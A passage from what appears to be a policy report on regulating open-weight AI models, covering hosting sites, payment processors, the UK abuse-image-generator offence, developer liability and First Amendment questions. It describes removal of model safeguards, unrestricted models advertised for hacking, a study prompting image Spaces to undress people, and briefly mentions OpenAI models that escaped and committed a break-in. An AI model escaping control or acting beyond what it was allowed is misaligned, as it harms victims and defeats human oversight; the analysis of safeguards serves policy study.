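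China's exemption for public technology is much like the American one for published weights, and the same limit on enforcement would explain it. Simplified licensing differs because developers must apply before releasing a listed technology, which gives officials a chance to refuse. Its effect depends on how officials define the listed technologies and how often they refuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

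The United States and China restrict nearly opposite things. The American order of June 2026 restricted foreigners' access to a model on the developer's servers, and the Chinese draft does not cover such access. China's licensing could apply to open models before release, when the American framework exempts them from review. If Beijing used licensing to hold back its best open models, American startups could lose future versions of the cheap models they had asked Trump not to ban, though they would keep the ones they had already downloaded.

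## Model-hosting sites and payment companies

Governments have mostly aimed their rules for open models at the companies that develop them. Many users never deal with those companies and instead get the weights from a hosting site, which chooses the models it offers much as a crypto exchange chooses whether to list Monero. The site has customers, suppliers and a reputation to protect, so outsiders can put pressure on it even where no law requires it to remove anything.

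Hugging Face, the best-known hosting site, lets anyone upload a model for others to download. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced in September that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. He reported that it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Hugging Face also offers Spaces, applications that run a model in a web browser, so the user needs neither hardware nor skill. Civitai, which specializes in image and video generation, also hosts models and sells the computing to run them.

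A site that only stores a model's files can do little except stop offering them, but one that runs the model could check each request before answering, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can.

### Rules and removals at Hugging Face

Hugging Face forbids content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorized access to them, and content that tries to generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* from the archive ConductAtlas. It also forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Users must also minimise the risk that an upload could produce child abuse or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this a duty on Australian users, though its summary describes it as general.

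These rules depend on what a model is for, and none of them forbids removing safeguards as such. A model's purpose is hard to judge when it will answer anything. A developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker (2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*) that removal only turns a model "into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, thinks freely distributing models without safeguards creates obvious risks, even if determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves.

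In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another unrestricted version of the model, and that other people's models advertised for attacks were still up. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated these models differently. If a site judges a model's purpose by its label, an uploader can easily get around a rule about purpose by describing the same file more blandly.

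Applications that run on the site should be easier to police. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined popular applications, called Spaces, that produce images or video. Using a language model to read each application's source code, they found that 3 percent checked the output and none checked the request. They then asked nine models behind popular image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph, and seven complied. According to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests.

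Bouchaud and Semenzin also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which had no sexual branding, logged requests and returned only an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 different submissions, of which 73 percent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent sought to undress or sexualize a person in the picture, and 6.7 percent, or about 53, concerned a minor. These are shares of requests, and the shares of users may differ because someone who got an error message may have tried again in other words. The researchers deliberately kept no account data that would show this.

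If these figures are roughly right, they count against the conjecture. The mainstream products' refusals did not remove the demand, and some of the people they turned away probably went to a site that didn't refuse. The fringe may account for a tiny share of all image editing but a large share of abusive image editing.

In a July letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face how many such tools it had removed. According to the letter, the company had reportedly conceded a "gap" in safeguards among some developers, but said it could not technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. A week after its report, AI Forensics described a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can produce such images. The prototype does not refute the company's claim, since testing an application once is easier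 than checking everything it produces, but it does suggest that the company could do more. The European Commission said it was examining the findings (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

### How many unrestricted models there are

Researchers have tried several ways of counting the unrestricted models on Hugging Face. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues started with a few known examples and trained software to find similar ones. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched for keywords, added everything published by 15 prolific uploaders, and had GPT-5 sort the results. Stokel-Walker reported how many models had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

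| Count | Date | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Unrestricted models among more than 700,000 language models | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original unrestricted models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Same period | Compressed copies of unrestricted models | 8,164 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with a relevant tag | More than 6,500 |

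The counts differ mostly because they include different things. None is exact, because 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting by hand, and counting tags misses any model whose uploader left the tag off. But every count is in the thousands, on a site with about 3 million models, so the conjecture is right that the fringe is small by number of files.

Use is harder to judge. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per unrestricted model, which would make about 179 million in all. But the tenth most downloaded model had 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least a seventh of the total, and a typical model has far fewer downloads than the average. Automated systems also download the same model repeatedly. The same study found that Hugging Face had marked only 16.5 percent of these models as not suitable for all audiences, a warning that leaves the files available.

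If Hugging Face deletes a model, copies that other users have published stay up. These users compress the model so that it fits on a laptop or a home graphics card, then publish the smaller version from their own accounts. One producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 such copies. Some are also in the library of Ollama, a program for running models at home. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects built on unrestricted models. Of these, 43 percent mentioned Ollama in their instructions, and 14 percent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

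10a Labs points out that three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies, so a site that acted against a few accounts could affect much of the supply. One of the three accounts and its 936 copies are no longer on Hugging Face. 10a Labs does not say whether the site removed the account or its owner closed it, and believes other people's copies of the same models are still circulating. Removing the big repackagers would probably slow the supply of new models more than it would shrink the existing stock. The number of original unrestricted models published also rose, from about 89 a month before an easier tool for removing restrictions appeared in November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards.

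### Civitai and its card processor

Civitai's users could download image models made by other users, or buy an on-site currency called Buzz and generate images on Civitai's computers. Many of the models were small add-ons that taught an image generator to depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 of them on Civitai and Hugging Face, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Ninety-six percent depicted women, and many uploaders signalled that the models were meant for making sexual images without consent.

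In early May 2025, Civitai banned some kinds of adult content and tightened its rules on real people because a payment processor had asked for changes. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that these concessions did not satisfy the processor. On May 20, Civitai warned users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that they would soon be unable to buy Buzz or memberships by card. The processor left a day earlier than planned. Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week.

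Two days after the first notice, Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, including harmless ones. It called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish that week. Civitai also partly attributed the decision to new laws in the United States and Europe. President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, a law against non-consensual intimate images, on May 19, but that law requires sites to take down particular images when victims ask and does not require them to delete every model of a real person. The payment companies' demand better explains why the removal was so broad and so rushed.

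Civitai's uploaders had a short time to retrieve their models, and users organized on the chat service Discord to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. That is about one-seventh of the 35,000 counted earlier, but the comparison is rough because the two counts used different methods and nobody knows how many models people kept on their own computers.

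Other users and model makers moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art, 404 Media reported in July 2025. By then Tensor.Art was also under pressure from payment companies and had "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies can make the same demands of each commercial site that users move to, because every site that charges individuals needs a way to collect the money. They have less leverage over a site that offers free downloads, as Hugging Face does.

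Civitai eventually split its business in October 2025, when it relaunched Civitai Green as a separate, supervised site for non-sexual content, with card payments (Civitai, 2025). The main site, which it described as "freedom-first", continued without them. Civitai's notice mentions no change to the ban on depicting real people. Zcash's developers made a similar arrangement for Binance, where customers kept access to the coin by giving up its private payments.

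### The British offence

Payment companies chose their targets privately, while the United Kingdom has written one into criminal law. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on April 29, 2026, creates an offence covering "child sexual abuse image-generators". A person commits it by making or adapting a thing for use in creating such images, or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

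The definition covers only tools that someone made or adapted to create abuse images, so it excludes an image model that is merely capable of producing them. It also appears to exclude a general model whose user removed all its safeguards for some other reason, though a prosecutor might use the user's messages or training images to prove the real purpose. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to create this material.

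Someone charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. This defence does not cover the person who made the generator. The law also protects people who received one unasked and got rid of it within a reasonable time, as well as police investigators, the intelligence services and the communications regulator Ofcom. Ministers can authorize other organizations to hold such models for testing.

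A hosting site does not commit the offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly after finding out. If the site is guilty, managers who agreed to the offence or deliberately ignored it are guilty too. The question is simpler than in Roman Storm's case, because a host that learns of a crime can delete the file, while Storm could not shut the Tornado Cash pools. The liability of foreign sites is less clear. For conduct abroad, the English version of the offence applies to British nationals and bodies formed under British law, and Hugging Face is an American company.

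The offence is not yet in force, so no one can have been prosecuted under it. The law has received royal assent, but the government must still set a start date for the offence by regulation, and the official text marks the sections as prospective. British courts do punish people for the images themselves. According to TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yapay zekayla çocuk istismarına verilen 2 yıllık cezaya Londra Polisi tepki gösterdi*, a man who made sexual AI images of women and children was sentenced to two years and four months, which London's Metropolitan Police called disappointing.

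Separate British offences for making or supplying tools that produce fake intimate images are now in force, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on them in October. The EU's amended AI Act goes further in one respect. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that it bans systems without reasonable safeguards against making this material as well as systems designed to make it. An ordinary image-editing application with no filter might therefore break EU law but fall outside the British offences.

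### Why governments did not tolerate these tools

The UK offence is an exception to the idea that states leave a small fringe alone. Its supporters did not need to show that many people used such models, and the government's factsheet does not discuss the safeguards on mainstream ones. The factsheet describes how offenders train models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material online, discovered one web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

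In the decision rule, V, the value to lawful users, is about zero apart from police work and testing, and H is large for each user, so restriction can be worthwhile even if it removes only part of the harm. Because the images were already illegal, outlawing a tool with no other purpose was a small step. Parliament did not have to decide whether general unrestricted models are worth having. Hackers' tools are harder to classify because a security team and a criminal may want the same program.

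Parliament included possession in the offence even though no intermediary can see a file on a private computer. The EU's ban on privacy coins spares private wallets, although a coin in a wallet is about as hard for police to find as a model on a disk. This suggests that governments spare private users only partly because enforcement is difficult. They are willing to criminalize possession when they see no legitimate reason for it, even if they expect to catch few offenders.

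The substitution explanation fits the payment companies somewhat better than it fits Parliament. Civitai could keep card customers because it had a non-sexual product to offer them, and the payment companies' demands applied to the part of its business that customers could not get elsewhere. But a card processor worried about its reputation would make the same demand whether or not a substitute existed.

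### Blocking the DeepSeek app

Italy and South Korea restricted the DeepSeek app in 2025 but did not act against the model, and its weights stayed on Hugging Face throughout. In January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in April.

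Regulators in Italy and South Korea objected to personal data reaching a company in China. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing, so the authorities had no reason under data protection law to pursue local copies. The blocks are therefore poor evidence that either country tolerated unrestricted models, or that it tried and failed to stop them.

A government worried about dangerous uses would have the opposite problem, because blocking the app would remove the supervised version and leave the unsupervised one. It could try to block its residents from the hosting site too. China has blocked Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*, but such a block also cuts off millions of ordinary models.

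### What is known about the effects

Access is the only measure for which there is some evidence. Civitai's ban made models of real people harder for casual users to find, and Tensor.Art's restrictions closed off an obvious alternative. Hugging Face's removal of one hacking model made almost no difference while close equivalents stayed up. The Civitai models re-uploaded elsewhere may also have been harder to use, since people had to know what to look for, although Spaces later gave beginners another way to make similar images.

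Nobody seems to have measured whether total use fell. *Deepfakes on Demand* gives a good baseline because its count was published in the month of Civitai's ban. Repeating its search would show how many models and downloads remain on the two sites, but it would miss private copies. 10a Labs did not search Chinese hosting sites or direct downloads either, so a fall on Hugging Face alone could mean that uploaders had moved.

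The evidence on criminal use is weaker. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. The British offence cannot have affected these figures, since it has not yet come into force. They provide a baseline for judging it later, but an imperfect one, because the charity's totals also depend on how hard it looks and how many reports it receives. There is no comparable series for payment pressure. The number of victims who would have been targeted if Civitai had kept its models is unknown, and so is e, the share of the harm that the ban removed.

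Among lawful users, those on Civitai probably lost the most. The site's ban on depicting real people had no exception for consent, so it covered an actor's model of their own face. It also covered a satirist's harmless picture of a politician. People can still make such models and keep them at home. The British offence should affect lawful users very little, although independent safety researchers will need permission to hold the models they want to study.

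No court has tested any of these measures. Users could hardly challenge Civitai's rules, because the payment companies could choose their customers and Civitai could choose its content. The British offence will reach the courts eventually, and the hard cases will probably involve a model that its owner adapted for legal pornography but that also produces sexual images of children. The prosecution would have to prove what the owner had adapted it for.

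## Liability for publishing model weights

A hosting site can take down a file, but the developer who published the weights cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A victim seeking compensation from the developer must therefore show that publishing the weights was itself wrong, even though someone else did the harm. Courts have rarely addressed this question for published weights, so lawyers argue from older cases about guns, machines and books.

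### What a claimant would have to prove

Suppose a laboratory publishes a model that refuses to help hackers. A stranger removes the refusals and publishes the result, and a criminal uses it to break into a clinic's computers. There are four main ways to hold the laboratory responsible.

| Route | Who brings the case | What they must prove | Effect of removing the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The victim | The laboratory owed the victim a duty of care, was careless, and so caused the loss | May break the link, unless the laboratory could foresee it |
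| Product liability | The victim | The model is a product with a defect that caused the loss | Often breaks the link if it counts as a substantial change |
| Government licensing | A regulator | The laboratory published without permission or broke a condition | None, because the breach is complete at publication |
| Crime | A prosecutor | The laboratory meant to help a crime, or made a forbidden tool | Little, except as evidence of what the laboratory knew |

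In a negligence case, the clinic would first have to show that the laboratory owed it a duty of care even though the two were strangers. New York's highest court refused to find such a duty in Hamilton v. Beretta (2001), a case about handguns that criminals had obtained illegally. It considered the link between the gun makers and the victims too remote and saw no evidence that more careful marketing would have prevented the shootings. A laboratory could also argue that the criminal would have used another open model. That defense is weak for the first developer to publish a model with a particular dangerous ability and stronger for later developers.

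A laboratory that publishes a model's weights may still be liable after a stranger modifies the model. Under a common rule in American negligence law, a third party's act does not excuse a defendant if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Removing safeguards costs little and is predictable, so it fits this rule. Adding a new ability, for example by training the model on unpublished virus research, fits much less well. Some models have no safeguards to remove. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) mentions WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails that criminals built on the open model GPT-J. GPT-J had no refusal training, so a victim would have to argue that publishing it in that state was careless.

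Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In September, senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The government would hold that power, not victims, but it could establish which steps count as reasonable.

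Under product liability, a victim need not prove carelessness but must prove a defect, which in American design cases usually means showing that a safer design was feasible. A safer design may exist for biology, since developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving material out does little to make a model refuse requests, so a claim about hacking would be harder to win. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product at all. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, complains about this disagreement in a template state bill, which justifies liability partly on the ground that developers have almost exclusive access to the controls that keep a model safe. That is true of closed models, but anyone who downloads an open model's weights takes over many of those controls.

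Modification could decide the clinic's case. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine, and a worker was injured. New York's highest court cleared the manufacturer because the employer had substantially altered the machine, and held that manufacturers need not design safety features that are impossible to get around. Courts in some other states hold manufacturers responsible for foreseeable alterations. The outcome might therefore depend on where the clinic sued.

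A laboratory is unlikely to be convicted of aiding a federal crime just because it knew that some unidentified user would misuse its model. Prosecutors must prove that it meant to help the crime succeed. The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view in a civil case, Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), when it ruled that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to remove supporters of the group behind it. A laboratory that publishes a general model would have a similar defense.

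### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have resolved some of this uncertainty. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million in damage. They would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling one. For a first violation, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation.

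The bill would have kept the original developer responsible for modified copies unless someone else had fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals takes millions of times less computation, so a laboratory would have had to consider before release what its model could do without safeguards.

Opponents said the bill would end open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that it would "shackle open-source development", partly because it required developers to be able to shut a model down. The final text addressed the shutdown objection by limiting that duty to copies the developer controlled. The broader worry remained, because a developer that could not rule out dangerous misuse of a model with its safeguards removed would still have had to keep the weights private.

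Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. His reasoning is nearly the opposite of tolerating a fringe because it is small. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not make them liable for what others do with their weights.

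### The European directive and free software

American courts disagree about whether software is a product, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines it as one. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, so it should not cover weights that developers have already published.

A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, including injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. The clinic could not sue for its lost income, but a patient could sue if the attack had delayed treatment and caused an injury.

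The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". A hobbyist who gives away a model under an open license probably qualifies, although the directive describes open source as shared source code and does not mention weights. It is less clear whether a laboratory would qualify. The directive's preamble treats software as commercial if the supplier receives money or, in most cases, personal data in exchange for it. A laboratory that gives away weights may receive neither, but it may also sell hosted access to the same model, and a court could decide that the free release is part of that business.

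If a company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, the company is liable for the model's defects and the volunteer who developed it is not. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then markets it becomes its manufacturer. A hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards and uploads it for free is probably not marketing it, so an injured patient would seek compensation from the laboratory, if its release was commercial, or from a company that ran the modified version.

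The laboratory could reply that its model was safe on release and that the hobbyist introduced the defect. The patient's best answer is that safeguards anyone can remove were defective from the start, since the directive takes reasonably foreseeable use into account. If the product was defective, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. But the patient must first establish the defect, and European courts have not yet heard this argument.

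### The SAFE AI Act draft

The most ambitious American proposal in 2026 is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined on November 19. They released draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, but have not yet introduced the bill. Jacobs said it includes civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the proposal, states could adopt stronger rules.

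*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This fits incidents like the July break-in by OpenAI's escaped models, but it fits the clinic's case less well. The criminal intended the break-in there and the laboratory did not, so the clinic's claim would depend on whose intention counts. If the user's intention counts, a laboratory would be liable for open models that misbehave by themselves but not for those that obey criminals. If the developer's intention counts, the laboratory could be liable for almost any misuse of a published model.

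Under one proposal, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A separate bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would go further by requiring approval before any advanced model is released.

Such a law could end some open-weight releases. Testers of a closed model can count the company's filters and monitoring as protection, but honest testers of an open model have to assume that users will remove them. The same model could therefore pass if it stayed closed but fail if its weights were published. The government could also require companies to maintain human oversight of their models, which no developer can do for copies on other people's computers. If officials applied that requirement to published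 weights, it would effectively ban the release of the models it covered.

But the bill targets frontier models, so most open models would not need permission, and Chinese laboratories could still publish from China. A strict version of the law would more likely end American open releases near the frontier than open weights in general, and some users would switch to Chinese models. Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, though the emergency power would begin almost at once.

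A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would go further by making developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or even a defect. All the frontier developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. If two developers contributed 30 and 70 percent to a loss of $1 billion, the victim could collect all of it from the first, which would then have to recover $700 million from the second. With an open model, the person who removed the safeguards is often anonymous and probably not a frontier developer, so the original laboratory would probably pay everything. The institute lists responsibility for open-weight releases among the bill's main provisions.

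### A safe harbor in exchange for weights

In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose encouraging publication instead. American laboratories want a safe harbor, or legal protection, from antitrust liability so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The proposal would grant it if the laboratories released capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule and each model first passed independent risk evaluations.

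They argue that developers turn to Chinese models largely because American open releases are unpredictable. They also expect regular releases to lower prices, since many companies can run the same published model and compete to sell access. American tests have found that Chinese models are much easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards, so switching to American ones might make ordinary use safer, but it would do little about people who remove safeguards deliberately.

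The protection would cover antitrust claims only. A laboratory that published on schedule could still face the clinic's negligence suit, even though it published partly because it had promised the government it would. Passing an independent evaluation would help the laboratory show reasonable care, particularly if the evaluators had tested the model with its safeguards removed. Testing only the version with safeguards would provide little evidence about the model the criminal used.

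### Are weights speech?

Any American rule on publishing model weights has to take the First Amendment into account. The amendment protects speech, and courts are especially skeptical of rules that require official permission before someone may speak. The closest precedents concern encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, holding that the export licensing rules for such code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

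Those rulings give developers of open models only limited help, because nobody can read billions of numerical parameters the way programmers read source code. People who consider weights speech answer that researchers learn by studying them, and that developers choose through training what a model will say. Opponents reply that most people download weights to run them. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. A government would probably defend limits on weights with the same argument.

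Vagle's advice to build speech protections into any licensing system is sensible, because a court that later decided weights were speech could strike down a system without them. The Supreme Court described the usual protections in Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and carry the burden of proof there. Quick decisions may be difficult for AI, since evaluators need time to find out what a model can do without its safeguards.

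Speech protection is less of an obstacle to liability after publication. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion for summary judgment, that it intended to help murderers. A person who publishes an unrestricted model and advertises it to criminals might therefore be held liable even if weights are speech.

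### Applying the control test to three people

The mixer cases depended partly on whether a developer controlled users' money. For AI, the nearest equivalent is whether someone can see a request and refuse it. Suppose the criminal in the clinic's case used the stripped model through a company that runs it for paying customers, instead of downloading it. The clinic could then try to sue the laboratory, the person who removed the safeguards, or the company.

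The test clearly singles out the company, which received the criminal's requests on its own servers and could have blocked them, added a filter or closed the account. Bitcoin Fog's operator was in a similar position because he held customers' coins. The clinic would still have to show that the company was careless, since some requests from hackers look just like requests from security staff. But the company cannot claim that it had no way to intervene, and it has money to pay damages.

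The test does not separate the laboratory from the individual, because neither could refuse the criminal's request. Yet most people would judge them differently. The laboratory tried to prevent misuse, and the individual deliberately removed the protection. But the laboratory also supplied the ability to hack, which took a great deal of money to build, while someone else could easily have repeated the individual's work. Liability might depend on what the individual knew and intended. If the individual advertised the model for attacks, they would resemble Samourai's founders, who invited criminals to use their service. A researcher who published the same file to study refusals would not, though they would have no more control over its use.

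The answer also depends on when a court looks for control. The laboratory had no control when the criminal attacked, but it had full control before publication, including over whether to publish. The Dutch court looked at the period before publication when it told Pertsev that he should have built in a way to act against abuse. On that reasoning, the laboratory could be responsible even though no known method makes a model's refusals permanent. Prosecutors argued that Storm controlled the service as a whole, although not the pools. A laboratory that publishes weights but also runs a download page, issues updates and sells hosted access would be open to a similar argument.

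Cloud companies fall in between, because a business that rents a server to someone running the stripped model can switch the machine off but does not normally read the requests. Under the test, it has some responsibility once it knows about a crime and little before then.

The company could also escape the test by selling customers a copy of the stripped model to install on their own computers. It could then no longer see or refuse their requests, so under a pure control test its responsibility would end with the sale. Customers would have the same model, but nobody would have a record of how they used it.

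## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The table compares the eight cases, and its last column gives the explanation that fits each one best. Tolerance, the idea that states leave a fringe alone because most people use the mainstream, is not the best fit for any of them.

| Measure | Point of control | Effect on access | Effect on criminal use | Survival in court | Best-fitting explanation |
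|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing Bitcoin businesses | Exchanges | Still easy for customers who identify themselves | Easier to trace; many criminals now use stablecoins | US appeals court backed a broad reading of the rules in 2026 | Reach |
| Delisting privacy coins | Exchanges | Harder to buy, still possible | Some darknet markets returned to Bitcoin; little effect on ransomware | Mostly private decisions; no test of the EU ban yet | Reach, with some support for substitution |
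| Sanctions on Tornado Cash | The software, and companies that connect users to it | Much harder through a browser, slightly harder for experts | Unknown; some criminals probably changed mixers | Failed in 2024 | Interest, for the retreat |
| Prosecuting mixer developers | People who wrote or ran the tools | Samourai closed, Tornado Cash stayed up | Unknown | One conviction upheld; both Tornado Cash cases unfinished | Interest, for the softer policy since 2025 |
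| EU exemption for open models | Developers above a computing threshold | No change | Unknown | No test yet | Interest |
| US exemption from model reviews | Developers of closed models | No change | Unknown | No test yet | Interest |
| Removals by hosts and payment companies; British offence | Hosting sites, card processors, owners of abuse tools | Harder for casual users | Unknown | No test yet | Interest, since abuse tools have almost no lawful value |
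| Liability for publishing weights | The original developer | No change yet | None yet | Hardly any rulings on weights | Too early to say |

Criminal use matters most for the conjecture, but its column has the least information. Only delisting seems to have changed what criminals do, and the evidence for that is uncertain.

The comparison holds best for intermediaries. Exchanges dropped Monero in places where no law required it, and Civitai deleted harmless models of real people to keep payment companies negotiating with it. In both markets, casual users lost easy access, while determined users found other ways to get the product. A regulator who pressures Hugging Face can expect roughly what regulators got from pressuring Binance. The markets differ in what people can do with the product once they have it.

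### After the download

People who hold Monero, including thieves, usually have to go back to an exchange or another dealer to sell it, because few businesses accept it as payment. Each sale gives an exchange another chance to ask for the seller's name. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can keep using it without returning to the site that supplied it. If they use it to break into a clinic's computers, they get what they want directly from those computers, and the site does not learn about the attack.

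People return for newer models. Z.ai published GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, according to the timeline in Lambert (2026), *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard. But a host that refused a user in August would have left them with the June model, which still works as well as it did then, whereas an exchange that refuses a thief leaves them with coins that are hard to spend.

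Many users of open models never download them. They send requests to a company that runs the model, and that company can close their accounts much as a cryptocurrency exchange can. For these users, the record of cryptocurrency enforcement is a fairly good guide. Running a model oneself takes effort. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models get into finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which it attributes to poor tooling.

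### Fewer users, same model

A privacy coin gets harder to sell and a mixer gets less private as users leave. A measure that deters only lawful users can therefore still inconvenience criminals, which raises e, the share of harm that a restriction removes.

Model weights have no such weakness. If every lawful user of GLM-5.2 deleted it tomorrow, a criminal's copy would write exactly the same code.

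Beginners depend on volunteers who compress models for home computers and write the software that runs them. Hugging Face (2026) reports that models from individuals and from groups with no clear home country make up about half of all downloads on its platform. If the volunteers quit, new models would be harder to install, but existing copies would keep working.

### Scarce hardware

The largest open models need computers that few people own. Compressed to half a byte each, as is common, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a home graphics card with 32 gigabytes. Even Moonshot, K3's developer, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

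Hardware therefore limits how many people can use a top model at once, but is less of an obstacle to one determined person. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*. Mozilla reports that the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of a widely used index of ability, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scores 23 points below.

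Attackers can also rent computing power. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports the cost of having models attack a simulated company network. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison. A cloud company could check who rents its machines, as exchanges check their customers. That might catch someone who needs thousands of processors, but someone who needs $46 worth of computing looks like any other customer.

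### Who will publish the next model

Volunteers can maintain a privacy coin with programming skill and spare time, but training a strong new model takes a great deal of money, and few companies that have it release the weights. Most capable open models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and some developers of open models struggle to raise capital because the weights are free. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories that deliver open models meeting set performance and safety standards.

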